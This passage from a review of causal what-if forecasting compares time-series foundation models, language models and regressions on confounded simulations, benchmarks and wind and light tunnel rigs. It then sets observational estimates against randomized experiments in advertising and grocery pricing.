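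Without z, no method can separate the two systems, and the regression, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 all gave nearly the same answer for both. Given past and future values of z, the regression recovered the whole difference between the true effects. Averaged over three pairs, Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 34%. The data were sufficient in this case, so the errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 came from how they used the data.

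Bai tested whether the networks' internal activations contain the relevant information by using linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a fact from those activations. Probes on Chronos-2 distinguished observational from randomized histories 96% of the time. They explained 80% of the variation in the true effect after randomized histories and 71% after observational ones. The corresponding figures for TiRex-2 were 94%, 90% and 86%. Bai concludes that the models represent the effect but do not use it when forecasting.

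That conclusion may be too strong. The probes learned from hundreds of examples labeled with the true effect, and no forecaster has such labels. Simple regression statistics from the raw histories predicted the effect even better, so the activations may only preserve the data needed to calculate it. Still, a small amount of retraining could plausibly help, because the activations retain the necessary information.

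### Wind and light tunnels

Bai also tested the models on two computer-controlled rigs called Causal Chambers. In the wind tunnel, the driver is the load on the intake fan, the target is air pressure, and the load on the exhaust fan serves as the common cause. In the light tunnel, the driver and the common cause are red and green lamps, and the target is a light sensor reading. A computer sets the fans and lamps by random walks, so the full dataset shows the true effect. But as Yule warned, unrelated random walks often move together for a while, so a short excerpt can look confounded.

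In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2's responses were 0.33 to 0.47 times the true effect, and TiRex-2's were about a fifth of it. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2's were 0.56 to 0.84 times the true effect. The wind tunnel responses also hardly depended on how closely the two fans moved together. The forecasts mostly did not respond to the driver, whereas in the simulations they had followed its association with the target.

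A forecast that responds too weakly to the changed input can have a smaller error than one that responds more strongly. The true effect in the wind tunnel is 16.4, so a method that always predicted no effect would have a typical error of 16.4.

| Method | Typical error with only the exhaust fan's past | Typical error with its future too |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 34.8 | 7.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
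| TiRex-2 | 15.2 | 14.1 |

The regression treated accidental associations between the fans as real effects, so it was less accurate than predicting no effect. When it was given the exhaust fan's future load, it was the most accurate of the three. The results also show that a simulation may not even predict the direction of a model's error on real equipment.

### Retraining on randomized histories

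Bai retrained Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series with randomized histories, which took five to eight minutes on a laptop. In those series, the driver's future path carries no information about the common cause, so inferring one from the other doesn't improve the model's forecasts during training. Retraining reduced the gap by 78% when the model had only the common cause's past, and by 82% when it also had the future values. But on 200 hourly series without a driver, the average forecast error rose by 47%. The median rose by only 10%, so the retrained model forecast a minority of series much worse than before.

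Most of the rise in the average came from forgetting. Mixing in artificial series of the kind used to train the original Chronos cut the rise from 47% to 10% without reducing the benefit. Bai then combined this with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a network through a small number of added parameters. Over three training runs, this recipe reduced the gap by 52% with only the common cause's past and by 61% with its future. The average forecast error rose by 1.4% and the median by 2.9%. Many other recipes had failed to meet the standard Bai set in advance, which required reducing the gap by at least 50% with a rise in forecast error of at most 5%, but this one met it.

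The less intensive retraining corrects less than these percentages suggest. When the true effect is zero and the model has only the common cause's past, the retrained Chronos-2 still gives an effect of 0.41, down from 0.47 before retraining and about the same as the 0.42 from an ordinary regression. The more intensive retraining lowers the false effect to 0.25.

Neither recipe gets the size of real effects right. In the light tunnel, the more demanding recipe produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times the true size. In the wind tunnel, the less demanding one left them at about half the true size. The less demanding recipe also worked less well for large changes. When Bai moved the driver by four standard deviations, the gap shrank by only 34% or 17%, depending on whether the model had the common cause's future values. If the common cause is missing altogether, no retraining can work in general,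 because a model that is right about one system in a matched pair will be wrong about the other.

### Training on interventions

*DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) provides a generator of simulated systems for training and testing causal forecasters. One of its test sets covers eight causal structures, with about 1,350 examples of each. In one structure, a recorded common cause moves both series and the driver has no effect on the other series. In another, the common cause is hidden and nobody could work out the driver's effect from the data.

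On new examples like those used in training, a network trained on examples with interventions got the direction of the effect right about 9 percentage points more often than a network of the same size trained only on observational examples. The advantage was largest, at 14 points, when adjusting for a recorded common cause was enough to find the effect. Chronos-2, an ordinary forecaster, showed no such benefit from receiving the driver's imposed value. It was right 62% of the time with that value and 63% of the time in the observational comparison.

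The advantage is only relative. On the full set of eight structures, the network trained on interventions was right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for predicting the target's past average. The test is also noisy, because the simulated intervention comes with new random disturbances that can hide its effect.

Bai used a later version of this test set and scored whether each model got the direction of the effect right. Chronos-2 had more accurate forecasts than any of the regressions, but it got the direction right only 68% of the time, compared with 77% for a regression that adjusted for nothing. Forecast accuracy was therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to predict the direction of the effect.

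Thumm and colleagues also used networks trained only on simulations of this kind to forecast real systems. After a sudden change to a wind tunnel's intake, the error in forecast fan speed was 48% lower than the error from repeating the last reading, although the forecasts didn't track the fluctuations that followed. For blood levels of the drug warfarin, the improvement was only 0.5%.

### Settings outside the past range

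A what-if forecast can also fail because the scenario lies outside the range of the past data. A shop that has only ever offered discounts of up to 10% has little basis for forecasting sales at 40%, even if it chose all its past discounts at random. WhatIf-Bench, the set of test problems from Ashok and colleagues, measures how well models handle such scenarios.

The benchmark takes 100 realistic target series from four simulators, including a power grid and a water network. Ashok and colleagues then impose known formulas for how each target responds to its inputs, because the simulators often behaved erratically or failed when inputs changed a lot. Each history contains 1 to 64 events in which one to five inputs temporarily move away from their usual levels. The model has to forecast the target during one more event, which either repeats past settings or goes beyond them. Inputs reach at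 most eight times their usual level in the histories and up to 20 times their usual level in the new events.

The benchmark has 37,665 of these tasks. The score, called skill, is the reduction in forecast error compared with repeating the target's last value. A skill of 70% means the error is 30% as large, and a negative skill means repeating the last value would have been better.

| Model | Type | All tasks | Repeated settings | Unseen settings |
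|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Language model | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | Foundation model | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | Regression with decision trees | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | Regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Among the foundation models, t0-gamma had the highest overall skill at 64.5%, followed by TimesFM-3 at 61.6%, Chronos-2 at 50.8% and TiRex-2 at 46.7%. Across all the models, skill ranged from 48% to 85% on repeated settings and from −7% to 50% on unseen ones. The language models received the numbers as text with meaningless variable names, so they could not rely on knowledge of power grids or traffic. They took several minutes per series, while most foundation models took less than half a second.

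The regressions fail on unseen settings because several responses in the water network rise roughly with the 0.4 power of the increase in the input. Raising an input to twice its usual level then raises the target by 1 unit, to eight times by 2.2 units, and to 20 times by 3.2 units. A straight line through the first two points predicts 4.5 units at 20 times the usual level. A decision tree repeats its value for the largest input it has seen, here eight times the usual level, so it predicts 2.2 units.

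Unseen settings were also harder when several inputs changed together. The two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached a skill of 75% with one input, but with five they fell to 19% and 15%, behind t0-gamma at 27%. Past variation helped Claude Opus 4.8, whose skill on unseen settings rose from 24% with one past event to 58% with 64.

This ranking doesn't show which models would pass a test for confounding. Ashok and colleagues set the inputs themselves, and every input affects the target, so a model that treats every association as an effect can still score well. Bai's main tests have the opposite limitation, since they change the driver by only one standard deviation. The two studies also cover different models. WhatIf-Bench uses TimesFM-3, which handles additional inputs without a separate regression, so the results for TimesFM-2.5 may not apply to TimesFM-3.

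### Scenarios in words

Some scenarios are easier to describe than to express as numbers. In *What If TSF*, Jang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models written scenarios for 114 forecasts of natural gas prices, the dollar's exchange rate and opinion polls. Nobody knows what would have happened in a scenario that didn't occur, so the researchers checked whether forecasts moved in the direction experts expected. They also checked whether opposite scenarios produced different forecasts, whether stronger conditions had larger effects, and whether irrelevant news left the forecast unchanged.

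OpenAI's GPT-4o moved its forecast in the expected direction 88% of the time, but it made a larger change in response to a stronger version of the same condition only 74% of the time. Adding descriptions of what actually happened improved 56% to 67% of forecasts, depending on the model. Passing these tests means a model's forecasts agree with accepted ideas about markets and voters. Passing is weak evidence about the size of an effect, and no evidence if the accepted ideas are wrong.

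### What the simulations leave open about real data

Bai chose how strongly the common cause influences the simulated driver and target. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a typical shop, so a false effect of 0.47 in the simulation is not an estimate of the error in a retailer's forecast. That error could be much smaller if prices change mostly for reasons unrelated to demand, or larger if managers adjust prices closely in response to demand.

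The simulated common causes are also simpler than many real ones. In Bai's system, z drifts around a fixed average, and Thumm and colleagues note that their test sets contain no trending or seasonal common causes. Yet Nixtla lists seasonal promotions as one of two reasons for price changes. Foundation models are good at recognizing seasonal patterns, so they may adjust for a Christmas rush better than they adjust for z. But if a shop runs a promotion every December, no model can separate the promotion's effect from that of the Christmas rush using that shop's records alone.

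None of these simulations includes people who look ahead, so a model that passes every test in this section is still subject to the Lucas critique.

To check a model on real records, Won replaces the driver's true future values with values from another period and measures how much the forecast error rises. If it doesn't rise, the model isn't using the driver, and its scenario differences are worthless. If it does rise, the driver's path helps the forecast, but that could still be because a common cause affects both the driver and the outcome.

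Bai tried the confounding test on a public record of a power transformer, with oil temperature as the target and electrical load as the driver. The regression coefficient was −0.25, implying that a higher load lowers the temperature, while Chronos-2 gave an effect of +0.08. The test needs confounding to vary between periods, but it barely varied in this record, so the test could not show which answer was closer to the truth. Bai concludes that only an experiment or a simulation could provide further evidence.

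## How what-if estimates compare with randomized changes in markets

Companies sometimes change their advertising or prices only for randomly chosen regions, stores or customers. Apart from chance, any difference in sales between these and the rest is the effect of the change, so researchers can check whether estimates from the company's ordinary records come close to it.

### Search advertising at eBay

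eBay pays search engines to show its ads beside search results, at a price per click. People search more when they are about to buy something, so clicks, advertising costs and sales rise together even if the ads persuade nobody. Intent to buy is a common cause of the driver and the target, like the crowd in the shop near the fair.

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) first estimated the return on these ads by regressing sales on spending. The estimate was 4,173%, or about $43 of revenue for each dollar of advertising. Adjusting for differences between regions and between days reduced it to 1,632%, or about $17 per dollar.

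eBay then stopped advertising on searches that did not include its name, in randomly chosen American media markets, for 60 days. Sales hardly changed. The estimated return was −63%, meaning that a dollar of advertising brought in 37 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. In a separate test without random assignment, eBay stopped paying for searches that did include its name on two search engines. Free search results recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks.

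The ads increased sales to new and infrequent customers, but most of the money paid for clicks by frequent customers who would have bought anyway. A what-if forecast whose only input is total spending would miss this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to cut the budget or redirect it.

### Advertising trials at Facebook

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 American Facebook ad campaigns from 2015 in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. Each campaign included about 2 million to 140 million users. Facebook randomly assigned each user to a test group, which could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, which could not. When a control user would have seen one of the ads, Facebook showed the runner-up in its ad auction instead.

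Advertisers without a control group often compare targeted users who saw the ad with targeted users who didn't. Gordon and colleagues imitated this comparison by discarding the control group. Users who saw the ad differ from those who didn't in ways that affect sales, partly because Facebook's software shows ads to people it predicts will respond. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, other profile details, census data on the neighbourhood, recent activity on Facebook, and a score that summarizes thousands of behavioural variables.

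In a randomized experiment, one retailer's campaign raised purchases by 73% among the users who saw it. Those users bought 3.16 times as often as test-group users who didn't see it, or 216% more often. The manuscript gives 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates rather than the increase. Adjusting for age and gender alone gave an estimate of 222%. With all the data, four methods gave estimates between 74% and 100%, and a fifth gave 37%.

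The estimates were much less accurate for other campaigns. In one, the experiment found an increase of 2.4%, while the lowest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group saw that ad, so Facebook's software could be very selective in choosing the likeliest buyers. Another campaign also had a measured effect of 2.4%, but the fully adjusted estimates ranged from −12% to −14%. In seven of the 14 campaigns that recorded purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The standard diagnostic did not reveal these errors, because the two groups were similar on the recorded variables after matching.

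*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison with 663 trials from November 2019 to March 2020 and more than 5,000 variables per user. The median trial had 7.3 million users and lasted 30 days. One of the paper's two methods, double machine learning, predicts who sees the ad and who buys, then relates what those predictions leave unexplained. The other compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad.

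| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Double machine learning | Comparing similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The newer method is better, but its median for late steps is still nearly five times the experimental median. Gordon and colleagues attribute this gap more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses ads using information from each auction that it does not normally store. That information is part of the adjustment set described under the second view, and no later analysis can adjust for it.

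### Marketing mix models

Models of total weekly sales don't have to explain which users saw an ad, but they do have to explain why the company spent more in some weeks than in others. The most common such model in advertising is the marketing mix model, which divides sales among channels such as television, search and social media. Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, describes its two main components. The first, called adstock, lets the effect of advertising carry over:

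a(t) = x(t) + α·a(t−1)

Here x is spending, and α works like L in the first section's model, except that it carries over advertising rather than sales. The second component, saturation, makes returns diminish. One simple curve is a / (K + a). With K = 100, doubling exposure from 100 to 200 raises the effect from 0.5 to 0.67, an increase of only a third.

To estimate a channel's return, the analyst sets its spending to zero, reruns the fitted model and divides the predicted loss in sales by the money saved. The return is therefore a scenario difference per dollar, and it has the same problems as any other scenario difference.

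Heusch explains that companies advertise more when they expect high demand, and that automated bidding systems also spend more when they detect signs of demand. Suppose a company normally spends $100,000 a week on advertising but doubles this before an expected rush. The rush on its own would add $300,000 to sales, and the extra advertising adds $100,000. A model that doesn't include the expected rush would attribute all $400,000 to the extra advertising, giving an estimated return of $4 per dollar instead of $1.

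A company can check what-if estimates with a regional experiment, in which it stops a channel's ads in randomly chosen regions and compares sales there with sales elsewhere. Modeling software can also use the results. Google's Meridian can use them to set prior beliefs about each channel's return, and Meta's Robyn can penalize models whose estimated returns differ from the experimental results.

Both approaches reduce each experiment to one number. Heusch proposes using the weekly gap between the two groups of regions, which also contains information about carryover. Earlier ads keep working for a while after ads stop, so the gap grows gradually. If α = 0.5 and saturation is negligible, it reaches half its full size in the first week, three-quarters in the second and seven-eighths in the third. Experiments at different spending levels also reveal the saturation curve. Heusch demonstrates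 the method on simulated data, where demand in the two groups is identical apart from noise. Real regions are alike only on average, so with few regions, a local event could distort the weekly gap.

Chen and Lim (2026), in *When Predictive Fit Misleads*, compare marketing mix models with 24 regional experiments at two advertisers. Chen works at Measured, a marketing analytics company, and the data come from client work. Each experiment switched off one channel in the test regions for 5 to 12 weeks. For each advertiser, Chen and Lim fitted four models that differed only in their saturation curves. All four fitted the 156 weeks of past data about equally well, explaining 98–99% of the variance for the first advertiser and 75–77% for the second. The table shows the returns for some channels, in extra conversions (the customer actions the advertiser counts) per $1,000.

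| Channel | Experiments | Best-fitting model | Range of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advertiser, social media | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 4.6 |
| First advertiser, online video | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First advertiser, display ads | 11.4 | 32.9 | 32.8 to 59.2 |
| Second advertiser, search | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 18.7 |
| Second advertiser, social media | 5.7 | 34.3 | 3.0 to 34.3 |

A manager who trusted the best-fitting models would have stopped the first advertiser's online video ads and expanded the second's social media ads. Choosing the model whose estimates are closest to the experimental results helps, but even that model's estimates differed from those results by an average of 85% for the first advertiser and 59% for the second. Experiments covered only six of the 16 channels, so the estimated returns on the other ten remain unchecked.

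Such errors can occur even when spending does not respond to demand, as in Chen and Lim's simulations. When one of the four candidate models was correct and sales had little noise, the best-fitting model also estimated returns most accurately in 76% of 320 datasets. When advertising's effect peaked a week or two later than every model assumed, that share fell to 35%, compared with 25% for a random choice.

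Calibration can also make estimates less accurate. When a correct model was available and sales had little noise, choosing a model by experiments whose typical error was 50% of the true return made the average error about three times as large as choosing by fit. Precise experiments were most useful when sales were noisy or the model assumed the wrong carryover. An analyst usually can't tell from past sales whether the assumed carryover is right.

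### Grocery prices

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, made a similar comparison for prices at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. For 35 weeks in 2019 and 2020, the chain set random prices for 409 products, including pasta, cheese and candy, in 82 stores. It repeatedly multiplied a product's price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, and sometimes left it unchanged. Another 34 stores set prices as usual. The experiment produced 389,890 random prices.

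The researchers estimated each product's price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The average was −0.34 in the test stores, where prices were random, and −1.97 in the stores that priced as usual. The test stores' average before the experiment was −2.05, so their customers had not seemed unusually insensitive to price.

The two estimates support opposite decisions. With an elasticity of −1.97, a 10% price cut raises unit sales by about 23% and revenue by 11%. With −0.34, unit sales rise by only 4% and revenue falls by 7%.

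In the ordinary data, 93% of price changes were temporary promotions. Adjusting for promotions narrowed the gap, but the estimates were still −1.08 in the usual stores and −0.32 in the test stores. Bray and colleagues also tried other standard corrections, such as using only the price variation that came from wholesale costs, but none reliably closed the gap. They suspect that the chain's prices respond to demand in ways the data don't record.

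Two reviewers questioned this interpretation in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (2026). Lars Roemheld calculated that with an elasticity of −0.34, a 20% price rise would increase revenue by about 12%. A typical grocer's net profit margin would rise from 2–3% to 13–15%, and it is hard to see why a chain would forgo so much profit. He suggested that staff may not have posted every assigned price, that shoppers may not have noticed unadvertised changes, or that popular discounted products may have run out.

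Roemheld also pointed out that random price rises and cuts may leave the cost of a full basket unchanged. That could explain much of the puzzle. Few people change supermarkets because one pasta costs more, but many might if everything cost more. An elasticity of −0.34 could therefore be right for the price changes in the experiment but badly wrong for a general price rise.

The anonymous second reviewer argued that a single elasticity is too simple because customers may respond differently at different price levels. Bray and colleagues had found a similar gap when they analyzed high and low prices separately. This weakens the reviewer's explanation but doesn't rule out more complicated demand curves.

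These estimates come from economists' regressions, but retailers who set prices with forecasting models face the same problem, and some now build their models differently. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (2023) describes a model for an online fashion retailer that applies double machine learning to demand. The model forecasts about as well as leading models when pricing policies stay the same, and better than them when the test period contains policies absent from the training data. The retailer has an advantage over Facebook's advertisers because it sets many of the prices itself and can record what it knew when it chose them.

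The most direct test of a pricing system is to let it set prices. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 randomized comparisons of algorithmic and manual pricing, covering 6.2 million articles. The algorithm raised a measure of profit by 6% overall, with no statistically clear change in the value of sales. This is good evidence that the algorithm chose better prices than the staff did, but weaker evidence that the predicted price responses were accurate, because an algorithm that overstates the size of every response can still outperform staff who make larger mistakes.

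### When the change has already happened

Companies often make a change without randomizing it and later want to know its effect. *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models* (2015), by Kay Brodersen and colleagues at Google, describes a method for estimating this effect, and they also released a software package for it called CausalImpact. The analyst chooses comparison series, such as sales in other towns, and fits a model to the target series using data from before the change. The model combines a trend, seasonal patterns and a regression on the comparison series. It then uses the comparison series' actual values after the change to forecast what the target would have been without it. The estimated effect is the actual target minus this forecast, with error bands computed from simulated forecasts.

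Suppose a shop has always sold 80% as much as its sister shop in the next town. After the shop cuts its prices, the sister shop sells 500 units a week, so the forecast for the first shop without the cut is 400. It actually sells 460, so the estimated effect of the cut is 60 units a week.

In this calculation, the analyst observes the outcome with the price cut and forecasts only the outcome without it, so the calculation doesn't use a coefficient on price. The model's forecast accuracy before the change is therefore relevant evidence, unlike in an ordinary what-if forecast.

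The method requires that the change not affect the comparison series. If the price cut drew 25 units of sales away from the sister shop, that shop would otherwise have sold 525. The correct forecast for the first shop is then 420, so the true effect on its sales is 40 units rather than 60, and the two shops together gained only 15. The relation between the shops' sales must also stay the same, a form of invariance. If a fair opened near the first shop in the week of the price cut, the estimated effect of the price cut would wrongly include the extra sales from the fair.

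Brodersen and colleagues tried the method on an advertising campaign that ran in randomly chosen regions. When they used search volumes as the comparison series, their estimate of the campaign's effect was close to the one they got by using the regions without ads. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single campaign.

### Limits of the experiments

Even very large experiments can be too noisy to settle a question. One of the 15 Facebook campaigns had 86 million users, and the confidence interval for its effect on purchases ran from −5% to 8%. Six of the 14 campaigns that recorded purchases had no statistically significant effect at the 5% level. Prices have larger effects, but estimates for individual cities can still be imprecise. *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?* (2020) analyzes a retailer's randomized price changes of 5% to 20% on five products and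 finds no significant effect in some cities.

Most experiments are also short. The online pricing tests lasted 4 to 10 days, and eBay's result for searches that include its name covers only short-term benefits. A brief discount may look better than a permanent one would because customers stock up. A brief pause in advertising may look harmless because people still remember the brand.

A more basic difficulty is that a test changes the prices of some products while the prices of similar ones stay the same. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) studies how well such tests estimate the effect of changing all the prices. Suppose a shop sells many similar pastas at $2.00 a pack, each pack costs the shop $1.20, and the shop discounts a random half of the pastas by 10%.

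| Situation | Packs sold per pasta | Profit per pasta |
|---|---|---|
| No discounts | 100 | $80 |
| Half discounted: discounted pastas | 140 | $84 |
| Half discounted: other pastas | 70 | $56 |
| All discounted | 110 | $66 |

Discounting all the pastas lowers the profit on each by $14. The discount looks profitable in the test because discounted pastas earn $28 more than the others, but much of that gain comes from customers who switched pastas.

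Randomizing whole stores or regions avoids most of this switching, but it leaves fewer units to compare, so the estimate is noisier. It also can't show how rivals would respond to a national price cut, because they may ignore a two-week test in a few towns but match a permanent change within days.
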